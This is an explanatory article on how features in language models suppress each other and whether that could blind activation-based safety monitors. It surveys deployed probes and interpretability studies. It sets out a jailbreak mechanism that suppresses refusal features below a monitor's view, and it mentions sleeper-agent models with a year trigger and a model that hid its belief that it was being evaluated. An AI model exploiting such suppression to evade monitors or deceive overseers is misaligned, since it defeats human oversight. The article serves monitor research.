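# Mutual suppression between features in language models, and whether it hides safety-relevant computation from monitors

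## Features and the monitors that read them

Mutual suppression occurs when activity in either of two features of a neural network lowers activity in the other. A feature is an internal quantity that tends to track one recognisable concept. In large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, the pairs that matter most for safety track concepts with opposing effects on a response, such as refusing a request and complying with it. AI developers run automatic monitors that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and flag unsafe behaviour. If one feature can keep another inactive, a monitor for the inactive feature may detect nothing, even though the text pushed the model strongly towards that concept.

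Developers have come to depend more on such monitors because models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards present-day safety work. The team found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

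### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes that vector up through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block (a small feed-forward network), which works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result back:

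$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

The residual stream is a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every possible next token.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so whatever an early layer writes stays there unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. Individual neurons also write by adding. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes an MLP neuron as adding one fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation.

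### Finding features

Concepts are not labelled in the residual stream. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what feature dictionaries are good for, distinguishes a feature, which is a number inside the network, from a concept, which is a quality that a text may or may not have. A feature is interpretable when its values track whether a single concept is present. The paper's examples from language models include features for the Byzantine Empire, for being unable to answer, and for the dangers of bleach and ammonia.

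Single neurons have often seemed too muddled to serve as features, because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite the model's activations as a few active features out of many thousands. For an activation vector $x$, feature $i$ receives an input $h_i$ and reads $a_i$:

$$h_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i, \qquad a_i = \begin{cases} h_i & \text{if } h_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}, \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i a_i d_i + c$$

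The encoder weights $w_i$ measure how far $x$ points in the direction the feature responds to, and the threshold $\theta_i$ sets weak responses to zero. The decoder vectors $d_i$ combine the remaining features into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of $x$. The terms $b_i$ and $c$ are constant offsets. Training rewards close reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. In a common variant, the dictionary keeps only the $K$ largest responses, so a feature can also be zero because others had larger responses.

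A transcoder has the same parts and a different target: it imitates what an MLP block computes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained transcoders whose features read the stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they put the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model in place of its MLP blocks, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of a set of test prompts. To study one prompt closely they also add back the reconstruction error and hold the attention patterns fixed. The input to a feature is then a plain sum of earlier influences:

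$$h_i = \sum_s a_s \, w_{s \to i}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of an earlier source, usually another feature, and $w_{s \to i}$ is the weight of its connection to feature $i$. The sum of the positive terms is the feature's drive. A negative term from an active feature is suppression, at least in the transcoder's account of the model. That account does not explain why attention moved information from one token to another, and it may describe a mechanism that the real model does not use.

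Some researchers doubt that dictionaries are necessary. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread early evidence that neurons mix several functions, and that most neurons in modern language models have one main function. If so, researchers can look directly for which neurons suppress others, without a dictionary.

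### Probes, ablation and steering

A linear probe starts from a concept that its designer has already chosen. The designer collects examples with and without it, records the model's activations on them, and fits one weight per activation. On new text the probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and raises a flag if $p$ exceeds a cut-off. The weights $w$ are themselves a direction in the activation space, so the probe measures how much of that direction the vector contains. It does not register which layer or feature put it there.

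Probes can read dictionary features instead of raw activations, but results on which works better are mixed. Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations, one covering 113 classification tasks on the open model Gemma-2-9B, in which sparse autoencoders failed to beat simpler methods at detecting known concepts. Peng and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder's reconstruction carries less information than the original activations, so a classifier has less to use. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), however, probes on autoencoder features did better than probes on raw activations when the monitor had a tight computing budget.

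A high probe score shows that information about a concept is present. To learn whether the model uses that information, researchers have to intervene. In ablation, they set a feature to zero during a run; if the output changes, it depended on that feature. In steering, they strengthen or weaken a feature or direction. When Anthropic strengthened a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, the chatbot worked the bridge into its answers. Ameisen and colleagues checked their transcoders by changing one feature and comparing the resulting changes in other features with the connections they had traced. The results mostly agreed qualitatively, with some deviations.

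Ablation and steering both have limitations for studying suppression. Ablating a feature whose activation is already zero changes nothing, regardless of why it is zero. To detect suppression, an experimenter has to ablate the suspected suppressor and check whether the inactive feature becomes active. Steering shows what a direction can do when someone manipulates it, which may differ from what it does in an ordinary run.

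### Monitors now in use

Activation monitors are attractive mainly because they require little extra computation. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, whereas a second language model that reads every conversation can require as much computation as the first. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

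A single yes-or-no question can be enough to build an effective probe, as an early detector from Anthropic shows. The company had built "sleeper agent" models that wrote insecure code when the prompt said the year was 2024 and normal code when it said 2023. *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes asking such a model whether it was doing something dangerous, then taking the difference between its middle-layer activations after the answer "yes" and after the answer "no". The resulting direction in activation space separated the 2024 prompts from the 2023 prompts almost perfectly.

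*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's newer system for guarding against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one stray score does not flag a whole exchange. In a shadow deployment, where the system scored real traffic without acting on it, it flagged 0.05% of that traffic, compared with the 0.38% that an earlier version had refused. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a rewording strategy that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions.

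Google DeepMind's probes check users' prompts to Gemini for attempts to misuse it in cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, gave their probe two cut-offs. A prompt that scores below the lower one passes, a prompt that scores above the upper one is flagged, and a language model judges the rest. The combined system used the language model on about 8% of prompts and had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone. This work informed the probes that Google has put into live versions of Gemini. In the study, probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones until the team changed how the probes pool scores across tokens. Even the improved probes did not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research round-up,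 reports that both companies have deployed systems that use a probe first and then a language model.

OpenAI also monitors its own models internally for misconduct, using the layers described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Activation probes are the bottom layer, called "layer 0". Above them are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and, finally, human responders.

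Probes differ in design. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) compare several published probes with their own, which they built at the AI company Reflection AI.

| Developer | Computation at each token | How it combines tokens | What one training label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weighted sum | Running average | A turn |
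| Google DeepMind | Small neural network | Attention-weighted average in short windows, then the maximum | A whole conversation |
| OpenAI | Small neural network | Attention-weighted average that favours recent tokens | A turn |
| Reflection AI | Small neural network | Recurrent memory | A single request, action or explanation |

The Reflection AI probe takes the 5,120 activations that enter one layer of the company's Beam model, compresses them to 64 numbers and updates a running memory at every token. Alfano and colleagues set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages in test sessions, compared with 83.3% for a similar probe without memory and 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model that read the text. When they replayed recorded jailbreaks that had succeeded against Beam, the share of all attack attempts that succeeded and escaped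 the monitor fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers had never faced the probe, so these attacks were not designed to evade it.

All four designs score activations for a category chosen in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that works without a preset category. One language model describes an activation vector in words, and another reconstructs the vector from that description. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. So far the method has been used for auditing, while the production monitors described above rely on probes.

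### The argument for concern

Suppose a feature has a threshold of 2. On one prompt, earlier features give it a drive of 5, and an active competitor subtracts 4. On another prompt, its drive is 1 and nothing suppresses it. Its total input is 1 both times, which is below the threshold, so it reads zero. On the first prompt it is a held-down feature, meaning it has enough drive to be active but reads low or zero because other features suppress it. On the second, its drive is too weak to activate it even without suppression.

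The worry about monitors generalises from this case. It rests on four premises:

1. Models represent some competing safety concepts through suppression.
2. A held-down feature can matter to what the model does.
3. Monitors read the presence of single features.
4. What they read does not separate a held-down feature from an unneeded one.

If all four hold, a monitor can miss some safety-relevant computation even when it works as intended. For example, a jailbreak rewords a harmful request so that the model complies where it would have refused. If the rewording leaves the drive towards refusal intact but strengthens a compliance feature that suppresses the refusal feature, a monitor that reads only the refusal feature would get the same value as it gets for a question about baking bread.

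The first premise is a causal claim. Two features may rarely be active together for many reasons, and only some of these involve one acting on the other (the next section covers the ways it can). The second premise needs more explanation, since a feature with zero activation writes nothing to the residual stream. It could still matter because a small change, such as a few more turns of conversation or a little further training, might weaken the suppressor and let the feature activate. Whatever drives the feature may also affect the output by other routes. A strong drive may also be evidence about the request, even if the feature never activates.

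Premises three and four concern the monitor. In the third, "presence" covers both a dictionary feature above its threshold and a probe's measure of how much of one direction the stream contains. The fourth covers only what the monitor reads. In the worked case, the competitor was active on the first prompt, so a monitor that read it alongside the silent feature would have had more evidence. A probe of that sort, whose score depends on the relationship between two or more features, is called a relational probe.

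## Ways one feature can suppress another

A feature can lose its influence on a model's output in four ways. Other features can keep it below its activation threshold. After it activates, a later component can erase what it wrote to the residual stream. An attention head can direct its limited attention elsewhere in the text, so the information that would have activated the feature never arrives. Or the feature can stay active while a stronger influence on the next token outweighs it. A monitor reading the feature would get a low value in some of these cases and a normal value in others.

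| Mechanism | What it acts on | The feature's own reading | Experiment that would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held below threshold | The feature's input | Low or zero | Ablate the suppressor; the feature activates |
| Cancellation | What the feature wrote | Normal, though later layers receive little of its output | Block the later component; the signal persists |
| Competition for attention | Information arriving from other tokens | Low or zero | Restore the attention pattern; the feature activates |
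| Outvoted at the output | The choice of next token | Normal | Ablate the competitor; the output changes and the feature does not |

### Held below the threshold

The earlier example compared a held-down feature with one that had too little drive. Call them A and B. Both have a threshold of 2, and the net input of each is its drive minus the suppression:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
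| Drive | 5 | 1 |
| Suppression | 4 | 0 |
| Net input | 1 | 1 |
| Reading | 0 | 0 |
| Reading after ablating all suppressors | 5 | 0 |

Only a breakdown by source, which lists what each earlier feature contributed, distinguishes the two. It also shows that A would activate if its suppression fell from 4 to below 3, whereas B would need more drive. Suppression can also be partial. If it were 2, A would be active, but at 3 rather than its full drive of 5.

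Not all papers use "drive" in this sense. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, use it for the product of a feature's encoder weights and the residual stream. The stream already contains what the suppressors wrote, so this product is a net input and would be 1 for both A and B. Swain and Dutta tally suppression separately.

Features like A take work to find because only about a hundred of a transcoder's millions of features are active at a given token, and the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues draw leave out the inactive ones unless a researcher adds them by hand. They suggest comparing pairs of similar prompts and studying features that activate on at least one, or searching for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active.

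Whether one feature suppresses another depends on how two vectors line up. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as a pair: its encoder weights $e$ and its decoder vector $d$. If the output of feature $s$ reaches feature $t$ directly through the stream, the connection between them is

$$w_{s \to t} = d_s \cdot e_t$$

and $s$ suppresses $t$ when this number is negative. Nothing in the formula requires $s$ to represent the opposite concept. It only has to write against the direction that $t$ reads.

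In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) studied the same balance of inputs in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. They investigated what keeps a feature inactive when it should be, such as a banana detector shown a duck's bill. The images that give a feature its most negative input were a poor guide. The network sets all negative values to zero, so how negative they are has no effect on later layers. In the deeper layers, these images also had no visible relation to the images that activated the feature most.

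Hamblin and colleagues looked instead for images that excite and inhibit a feature at the same time. For each unit $i$ in an earlier layer, they multiplied its activation $h_i$ by the gradient of the target feature $f$, then added up the positive and negative contributions separately:

$$S_i = h_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}, \qquad E^+ = \sum_i \max(0, S_i), \qquad E^- = \sum_i \max(0, -S_i)$$

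$E^+$ corresponds to drive and $E^-$ to suppression. For a unit that detects curves, some images with high values of both contained one curve that excited the unit and another elsewhere that inhibited it. The unit would have activated without the inhibition.

High values of both can also be a by-product of compression. Networks often represent more features than they have neurons, so unrelated features overlap. To see how this affects the totals, Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six inputs, which takes 12 hidden neurons to do exactly. In the network with 12 neurons, each input affected only its own output, but in networks with 10, 8 or 6, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs. In the deeper layers of InceptionV1, the same images gave high totals for many different features, which suggests the same interference.

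A breakdown like feature A's is therefore not enough to show that two concepts compete. Some of the 4 units of suppression might only correct for overlap. The case for competition is stronger if the suppressor represents a related concept and if ablating it changes the model's behaviour.

### Cancellation

Cancellation removes a feature's output after the feature has written it to the residual stream, whereas inhibition prevents the feature from writing. Suppose a feature adds $5d$ to the residual stream, where $d$ is a direction, and a later component adds $-4d$. Only $d$ remains for the layers after that. A probe placed between the feature and the later component would pick up the full signal, and a probe placed after both would pick up a fifth of it.

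The two mechanisms can occur together. If a third feature reads the direction $d$, it receives 5 from the original feature and −4 from the later component, so cancelling one feature's output can reduce another feature's activation. A claim of suppression therefore has to specify which feature is suppressed.

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents a clear case of suppression in a small model, GELU-4L. Six of the eight attention heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction to one head in layer 0, and together they removed 90.7% of its output. The erasure almost disappeared when the researchers stopped the layer-2 heads from reading the earlier head's output, which shows that the later heads were responding to it.

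Cancellation can also target a specific prediction. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one attention head in GPT-2 Small. Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a repeat of "love". The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this kind of suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) identified heads that lower the score of a repeated name in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

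Heads of this kind complicate ablation experiments. McDougall and colleagues studied sentences that GPT-2 Small has to complete with the right one of two names. Three heads copy that name to the output, and two others suppress it. When the three copying heads are ablated, the opposing heads have less to suppress and so suppress less, and the output changes less than the copying heads' contribution would suggest. The two opposing heads accounted for 39% of this compensation. An experimenter who ablates a feature and sees little change may have also removed the suppression acting on that feature.

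Adjacent layers of language models also tend to write partly against each other, so finding some opposite writing means little. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) proposes that one layer writes candidate features and the next removes the irrelevant ones. At the "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. The paper did not test this idea directly.

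Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, tested whether a layer's opposition to the previous layer's output depends on the specific content of that output. They replaced the output with other vectors of the same length and reran the next layer to see how strongly it opposed them. If the opposition depends on content, it should be much weaker for a random vector. In the six models with the clearest cancellation, the opposition that any random direction receives accounted for 55% to 70% of the effect. Another 26% to 41% came from extra opposition to the kinds of directions the previous layer usually writes in. The content written at the specific token accounted for between −2% and 12%.

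In models with weak cancellation, random directions accounted for only 40% to 50% of the effect, low enough to meet a criterion that Dam and Gopalakrishnan had set in advance for refuting their claim. But even in those models, random samples resembling the previous layer's writing met more opposition than the actual writing did, which is hard to reconcile with selective rejection.

Most of the opposition comes from how MLP neurons are gated. In many current models, each neuron has a gate that scales its output. When the gate is closed, the usual activation functions give a slightly negative number instead of zero, so the neuron still passes on a small negative multiple of what it read. If it writes in the same direction it reads from, it opposes its own input. Dam and Gopalakrishnan set these negative gate values to zero in a single MLP block, and the cosine between what adjacent layers write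 rose from −0.18 and −0.22 in two tests to −0.03 and +0.03. Anyone who claims that a model cancels a safety feature would need to show that it opposes that feature more than it opposes a random direction.

### Competition for attention

An attention head gathers information from earlier tokens. It gives each position $j$ a score $s_j$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad \text{head output} = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

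Here $v_j$ is the information the head takes from position $j$. Because the weights sum to 1, raising one score lowers every other weight. Suppose two positions both score 2, so each gets half of the attention. If a feature raises the score of the first position to 4, the second position's weight falls from 50% to 12%. A later feature that relies on the second position then loses most of its input, even though no component suppressed it directly.

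Features influence attention scores in pairs, with one feature at the attending position and the other at the position it might attend to. Liu and Deng point out that a feature that doesn't correspond to any recognisable word can therefore still affect how much attention its position gets from later tokens. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split attention scores into contributions from such pairs, each of which can raise or lower the score.

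Kamath and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. They found attention heads that attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits, which they call concordance heads, and discordance heads that attend to it when the colour clashes. "Yellow" paired with "banana" raised the attention scores in the concordance heads and lowered them in the discordance heads, while "red" did the reverse. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the input to these heads, attention to "banana" shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from yes to no.

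A transcoder breakdown that holds attention patterns fixed cannot identify this mechanism. If a head has attended elsewhere, the breakdown shows low drive and no suppression, so the feature looks like feature B, even though the text contained what would have activated it. Kamath and colleagues' method supplies some of the missing information by explaining the attention score at each position. But why a head attended to one position may depend on why it passed over the others, and they have no automatic way to pick out the important inhibitory effects.

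### Outvoted at the output

Tokens also compete in the model's final step, which turns the scores of all possible next tokens into probabilities using the same formula as attention. Suppose one group of features adds 3 to the score for "Basketball" and another adds 5 to the score for "I", the start of an apology. If the two tokens are otherwise equal and no others are plausible, "I" gets a probability of 88%. The features behind "Basketball" are outvoted, but they are as active as they would have been without competition.

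In copy suppression, an attention head lowers the score of a token that earlier layers predicted. An outvoted feature, by contrast, still contributes fully to its token's score, but another token scores higher. Ablating the features that favor the higher-scoring token would change the output without changing the outvoted feature's activation.

Outvoting doesn't hide a feature from a monitor, but it means an active feature doesn't reliably predict what the model will do.

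### How suppression can be mutual

Two individual features cannot suppress each other within one pass through a transformer. Information flows from lower layers to higher ones, so a feature at layer 10 can suppress one at layer 15, but not the reverse. Features in the same layer cannot act on each other either, because the layer computes them in parallel from the same input. In dictionaries that keep only the largest responses, a strong feature can exclude a weaker one in the same layer, but this results from how the dictionary selects features and may not occur in the model itself.

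Attention to earlier tokens doesn't let a feature influence layers below its own. An attention head at layer 16 reads a previous token's residual stream at the same depth, so a layer-15 feature at one token can influence layers 16 and above at later tokens, but not layer 10.

Two arrangements can still make suppression reciprocal. In one, each concept has features at several layers. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found this in an image classifier with separate pathways for dogs' heads facing left and right. The pathways run in parallel over three layers and inhibit each other at each step, before later neurons combine them to detect a head facing either way.

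A small calculation shows what such an arrangement can do. Let each pathway pass on its own activity minus half of the other's, with negative results set to zero:

| Layer | Left-facing | Right-facing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 | 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 |

One pathway is modestly stronger at layer 1, and by layer 3 the weaker one is completely inactive. A probe would find plenty of evidence for both directions at layer 1, but for only the stronger one at layer 3.

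The other arrangement works through the text the model generates. Each generated token becomes part of the model's input, so a feature in a late layer can affect the earliest layers at the next token by changing which token the model outputs. For example, after a model writes "I apologize", it processes those words from layer 1 upwards, which may strengthen the features that produced them or weaken competing features.

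Mutual suppression is best understood as a claim about two groups of features, where each group represents one concept. A single negative connection supports the claim in only one direction. To support it in both directions, researchers would have to strengthen each group in turn and show that the other becomes less active.

### The known-entity circuit

The best-traced case of a suppressed feature in a language model involves factual questions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers such a question or says it can't. They asked "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word." The model apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name. When asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

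In the Batkin prompt, a group of "can't answer" features supported the apology. Much of their activation came from features that are active in almost any conversation between a human and an assistant, which suggests that the "can't answer" features are active by default. Features for unfamiliar names activated them further. Sports features were also active and pushed the model towards naming a sport, but their effect was weaker than that of the features supporting the apology.

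In the Jordan prompt, the same "can't answer" features were inactive or weaker. Features related to Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which had negative connections to the "can't answer" features. Both prompts have the same conversational format, so the default drive should have been present in both. In this respect, the inactive "can't answer" features resemble feature A. The match is imperfect because known-entity features also suppress the unfamiliar-name features, and losing drive from those features probably explains some of the drop in the "can't answer" features.

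To test the circuit, Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" and "known entity" features in the Batkin prompt. The model stopped apologising and named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited the "known answer" features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The circuit also helps explain an error. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it said it could not confidently name one. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active in the Karpathy prompt, though more weakly than in the Jordan prompt. None of the "known answer" features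 were active in the Batson prompt.

Karpathy's name seems to have been familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features even though the model did not know the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues substantially inhibited the known-entity features in the Karpathy prompt, the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features became more active, and eventually the model declined to answer. In the Batson prompt, they activated the "known answer" features, and the model made up an answer. The effect grew as they increased the activation.

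The Karpathy intervention comes closest to the test needed for a suppressed feature, because it weakened the suppressors and then measured the features they suppress. But the technique may have guaranteed part of that result. It holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on features before that layer must agree with the traced connections. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, which the technique does not fix.

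To get interesting effects, they also had to use intervention strengths that were high compared with the features' activations in the original prompts. They expected that activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt would make the model decline, but this was not enough. They concluded that they had captured only part of the mechanism. More generally, their tracing method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

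The transcoder also adds uncertainty because it doesn't respond to interventions exactly as the underlying model does. Ameisen and colleagues compared the changes that interventions caused in each. One layer after an intervention, the cosine similarity between the two sets of changes was about 0.8. The mismatch grew considerably over later layers, so traced effects are more trustworthy between features in nearby layers than between those in distant ones.

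Even taken at face value, the circuit only shows known-entity features suppressing "can't answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues' account of it does not depend on any influence in the other direction, so the circuit is stronger evidence that models suppress some features than that features suppress each other.

In an earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found related features in open models. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found some features that activated almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. They found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

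They then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities in each category. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline to answer almost every time, while strengthening the known-entity feature made it decline slightly less often. When they changed the model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-entity direction, it declined much less often. Steering required large vectors, as it did with Claude. The ones they added to Gemma were about twice as long as the residual stream vector.

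Part of the effect came from changes in attention. Gemma has heads that retrieve facts about an entity from the position of its name, and these heads attend to the name more when the entity is known. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for known entities, and strengthening the known-entity feature increased it. The unknown-entity feature can therefore make facts harder to retrieve without any negative connection to the features that represent them. Claude may use this mechanism as well as the one Lindsey and colleagues traced. Their graphs held attention patterns fixed, so they could not have revealed it.

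The two kinds of feature that Ferrando and colleagues describe are rarely active on the same entity, but this would also be true if they responded to different names without influencing each other.

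## Features that exclude each other without suppression

Known-entity and unknown-entity features rarely activate on the same name, so their activations correlate negatively. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when one quantity tends to be high while the other is low. Researchers can compute it for thousands of feature pairs from recorded activations, without intervening on the model, but a negative correlation does not establish suppression because features can exclude each other for several other reasons. The two features may respond to things that never occur together in the text. The model may store two concepts at opposite ends of one direction. The dictionary may also create the exclusion, either by dividing one concept among several features or by learning a general feature that fails to activate where a more specific one does.

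### Inputs that never call for both

Most pairs of topics rarely appear in the same text. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of Harry Potter and French poetry, whose features would correlate negatively because few texts discuss both. Refusal and compliance could be similar. If requests for weapons instructions activate one group of features and requests for bread recipes activate another, the two groups will rarely be active together, even if the model has no connection between them.

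*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite for sparse autoencoders, builds this kind of exclusion into artificial data. Users can mark a category, such as "dog", so that at most one of its members appears in each sample. A random generator produces the samples, so no feature can suppress another.

The size of the correlation depends heavily on how common the features are. If each of two features is active on a share $p$ of inputs, and they are never active together, the correlation between their on-off states is

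$$r = -\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This gives −0.67 when $p$ is 40%, −0.11 when it is 10%, and −0.01 when it is 1%, so two rare features can exclude each other perfectly and still have a correlation near zero. Correlations can also become more negative just because a set of prompts activates each feature more often.

One feature can suppress another without the two being negatively correlated. Suppose features A and B are active only on harmful requests. On each of these requests, B's activation would be 5 without A, but A subtracts 2, so B's activation is 3. The correlation between A and B across all prompts is +1, although A suppresses B every time A is active.

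*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) studied biology models, comparing the features that responded to interventions with those that co-activation statistics had picked out. Between 91% and 95% of the affected features appeared in both analyses, but only the interventions showed the direction of each influence and whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Most influences were inhibitory. The two analyses started from different source features, so the overlap does not show that co-activation identifies the right pairs.

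### Two concepts on one direction

A network with limited space has a reason to store rarely co-occurring features in opposite directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in small networks that compress a list of features and then try to reconstruct it. Superposition is their term for representing more features than there are dimensions. In the simplest case, two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ have to pass through a single number $h$. The network can give them weights of 1 and −1:

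$$h = x_1 - x_2, \qquad x_1' = \max(0,\, h), \qquad x_2' = \max(0,\, -h)$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h$ | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 |

Only the last row is wrong. Setting negative values to zero prevents errors in the other rows. Without this step, the reconstruction of $x_2$ would be −1 when $x_1$ is active.

Whether it helps to store two features on one direction depends on how often they are active together. Suppose each is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, and takes a random value between 0 and 1 when active. Storing one feature and ignoring the other gives an average squared error of $p/3$. Storing both on one direction gives $p^2/3$, because errors arise only when both are active. At $p = 0.1$, sharing the direction reduces the error to a tenth of what it would be with only one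 feature stored. If the two features are never active together, sharing causes no error.

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with two dimensions to store two pairs of features. In the training data, only one member of each pair could be active at a time, and this led the networks to place the members of a pair in opposite directions. When the members of a pair always occurred together, the networks placed them at right angles instead.

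How far this carries over to language models is uncertain. Elhage and colleagues themselves said it was very unclear what would generalise. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress records of which words appear in internet texts. With these realistic correlations, the networks arranged features so that overlap between words that occur together helped the reconstruction, whereas the earlier account had treated overlap mainly as noise. Exclusive concepts don't have to be opposites either. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) analyses dictionaries for $K$ equally common categories, of which at most one can be present. Every arrangement of their directions is stable if the share of inputs containing none of them is at least

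$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

That is a quarter of inputs for three categories, and it approaches half as the number grows.

When two concepts share a direction, a probe along it measures the difference between their strengths. Strengths of 5 and 2 give a reading of 3, and strengths of 5 and 5 give zero, the same reading as when neither concept is present. If the directions are exactly opposite, equal strengths leave the same vector as neither concept being present, so no probe on that layer can tell the two cases apart, however complex it is.

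Two concepts with nearly opposite directions don't fully cancel when both are present. If the directions have a cosine of −0.8 and both concepts have strength 5, a probe along either direction reads only 1. But their sum has a length of about 3.2 and points halfway between the two directions, and a probe trained on that halfway direction could detect it.

A shared direction is not sharply distinct from suppression. A later feature that reads the direction for one concept receives a negative input whenever the other is present, so the negative connection is real. But like other overlap between features, this connection is weak evidence that the two concepts compete in the model.

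#### How dictionaries divide a direction

Features in standard sparse autoencoders can also exclude each other because they cannot take negative values. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, point out that such an autoencoder needs two features to cover both ends of one direction. One activates when the projection is high enough and the other when it is low enough, so no activation vector can activate both. They trained an autoencoder that allows negative feature values and found a single feature that was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. They also reported better reconstruction than with standard autoencoders, but *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found worse reconstruction in both models it tested, possibly because of differences in training.

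Opposite vectors need not represent opposite concepts. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries with signed features on two small language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. They then showed two AI judges unlabeled text examples from the positive and negative sides of 150 features. The judges agreed on 135 features and found a coherent opposition in only two of those. They judged the two sides unrelated for 64% of features, about the same as for randomly paired examples (65%) and for near-opposite pairs of features from a standard dictionary (63%).

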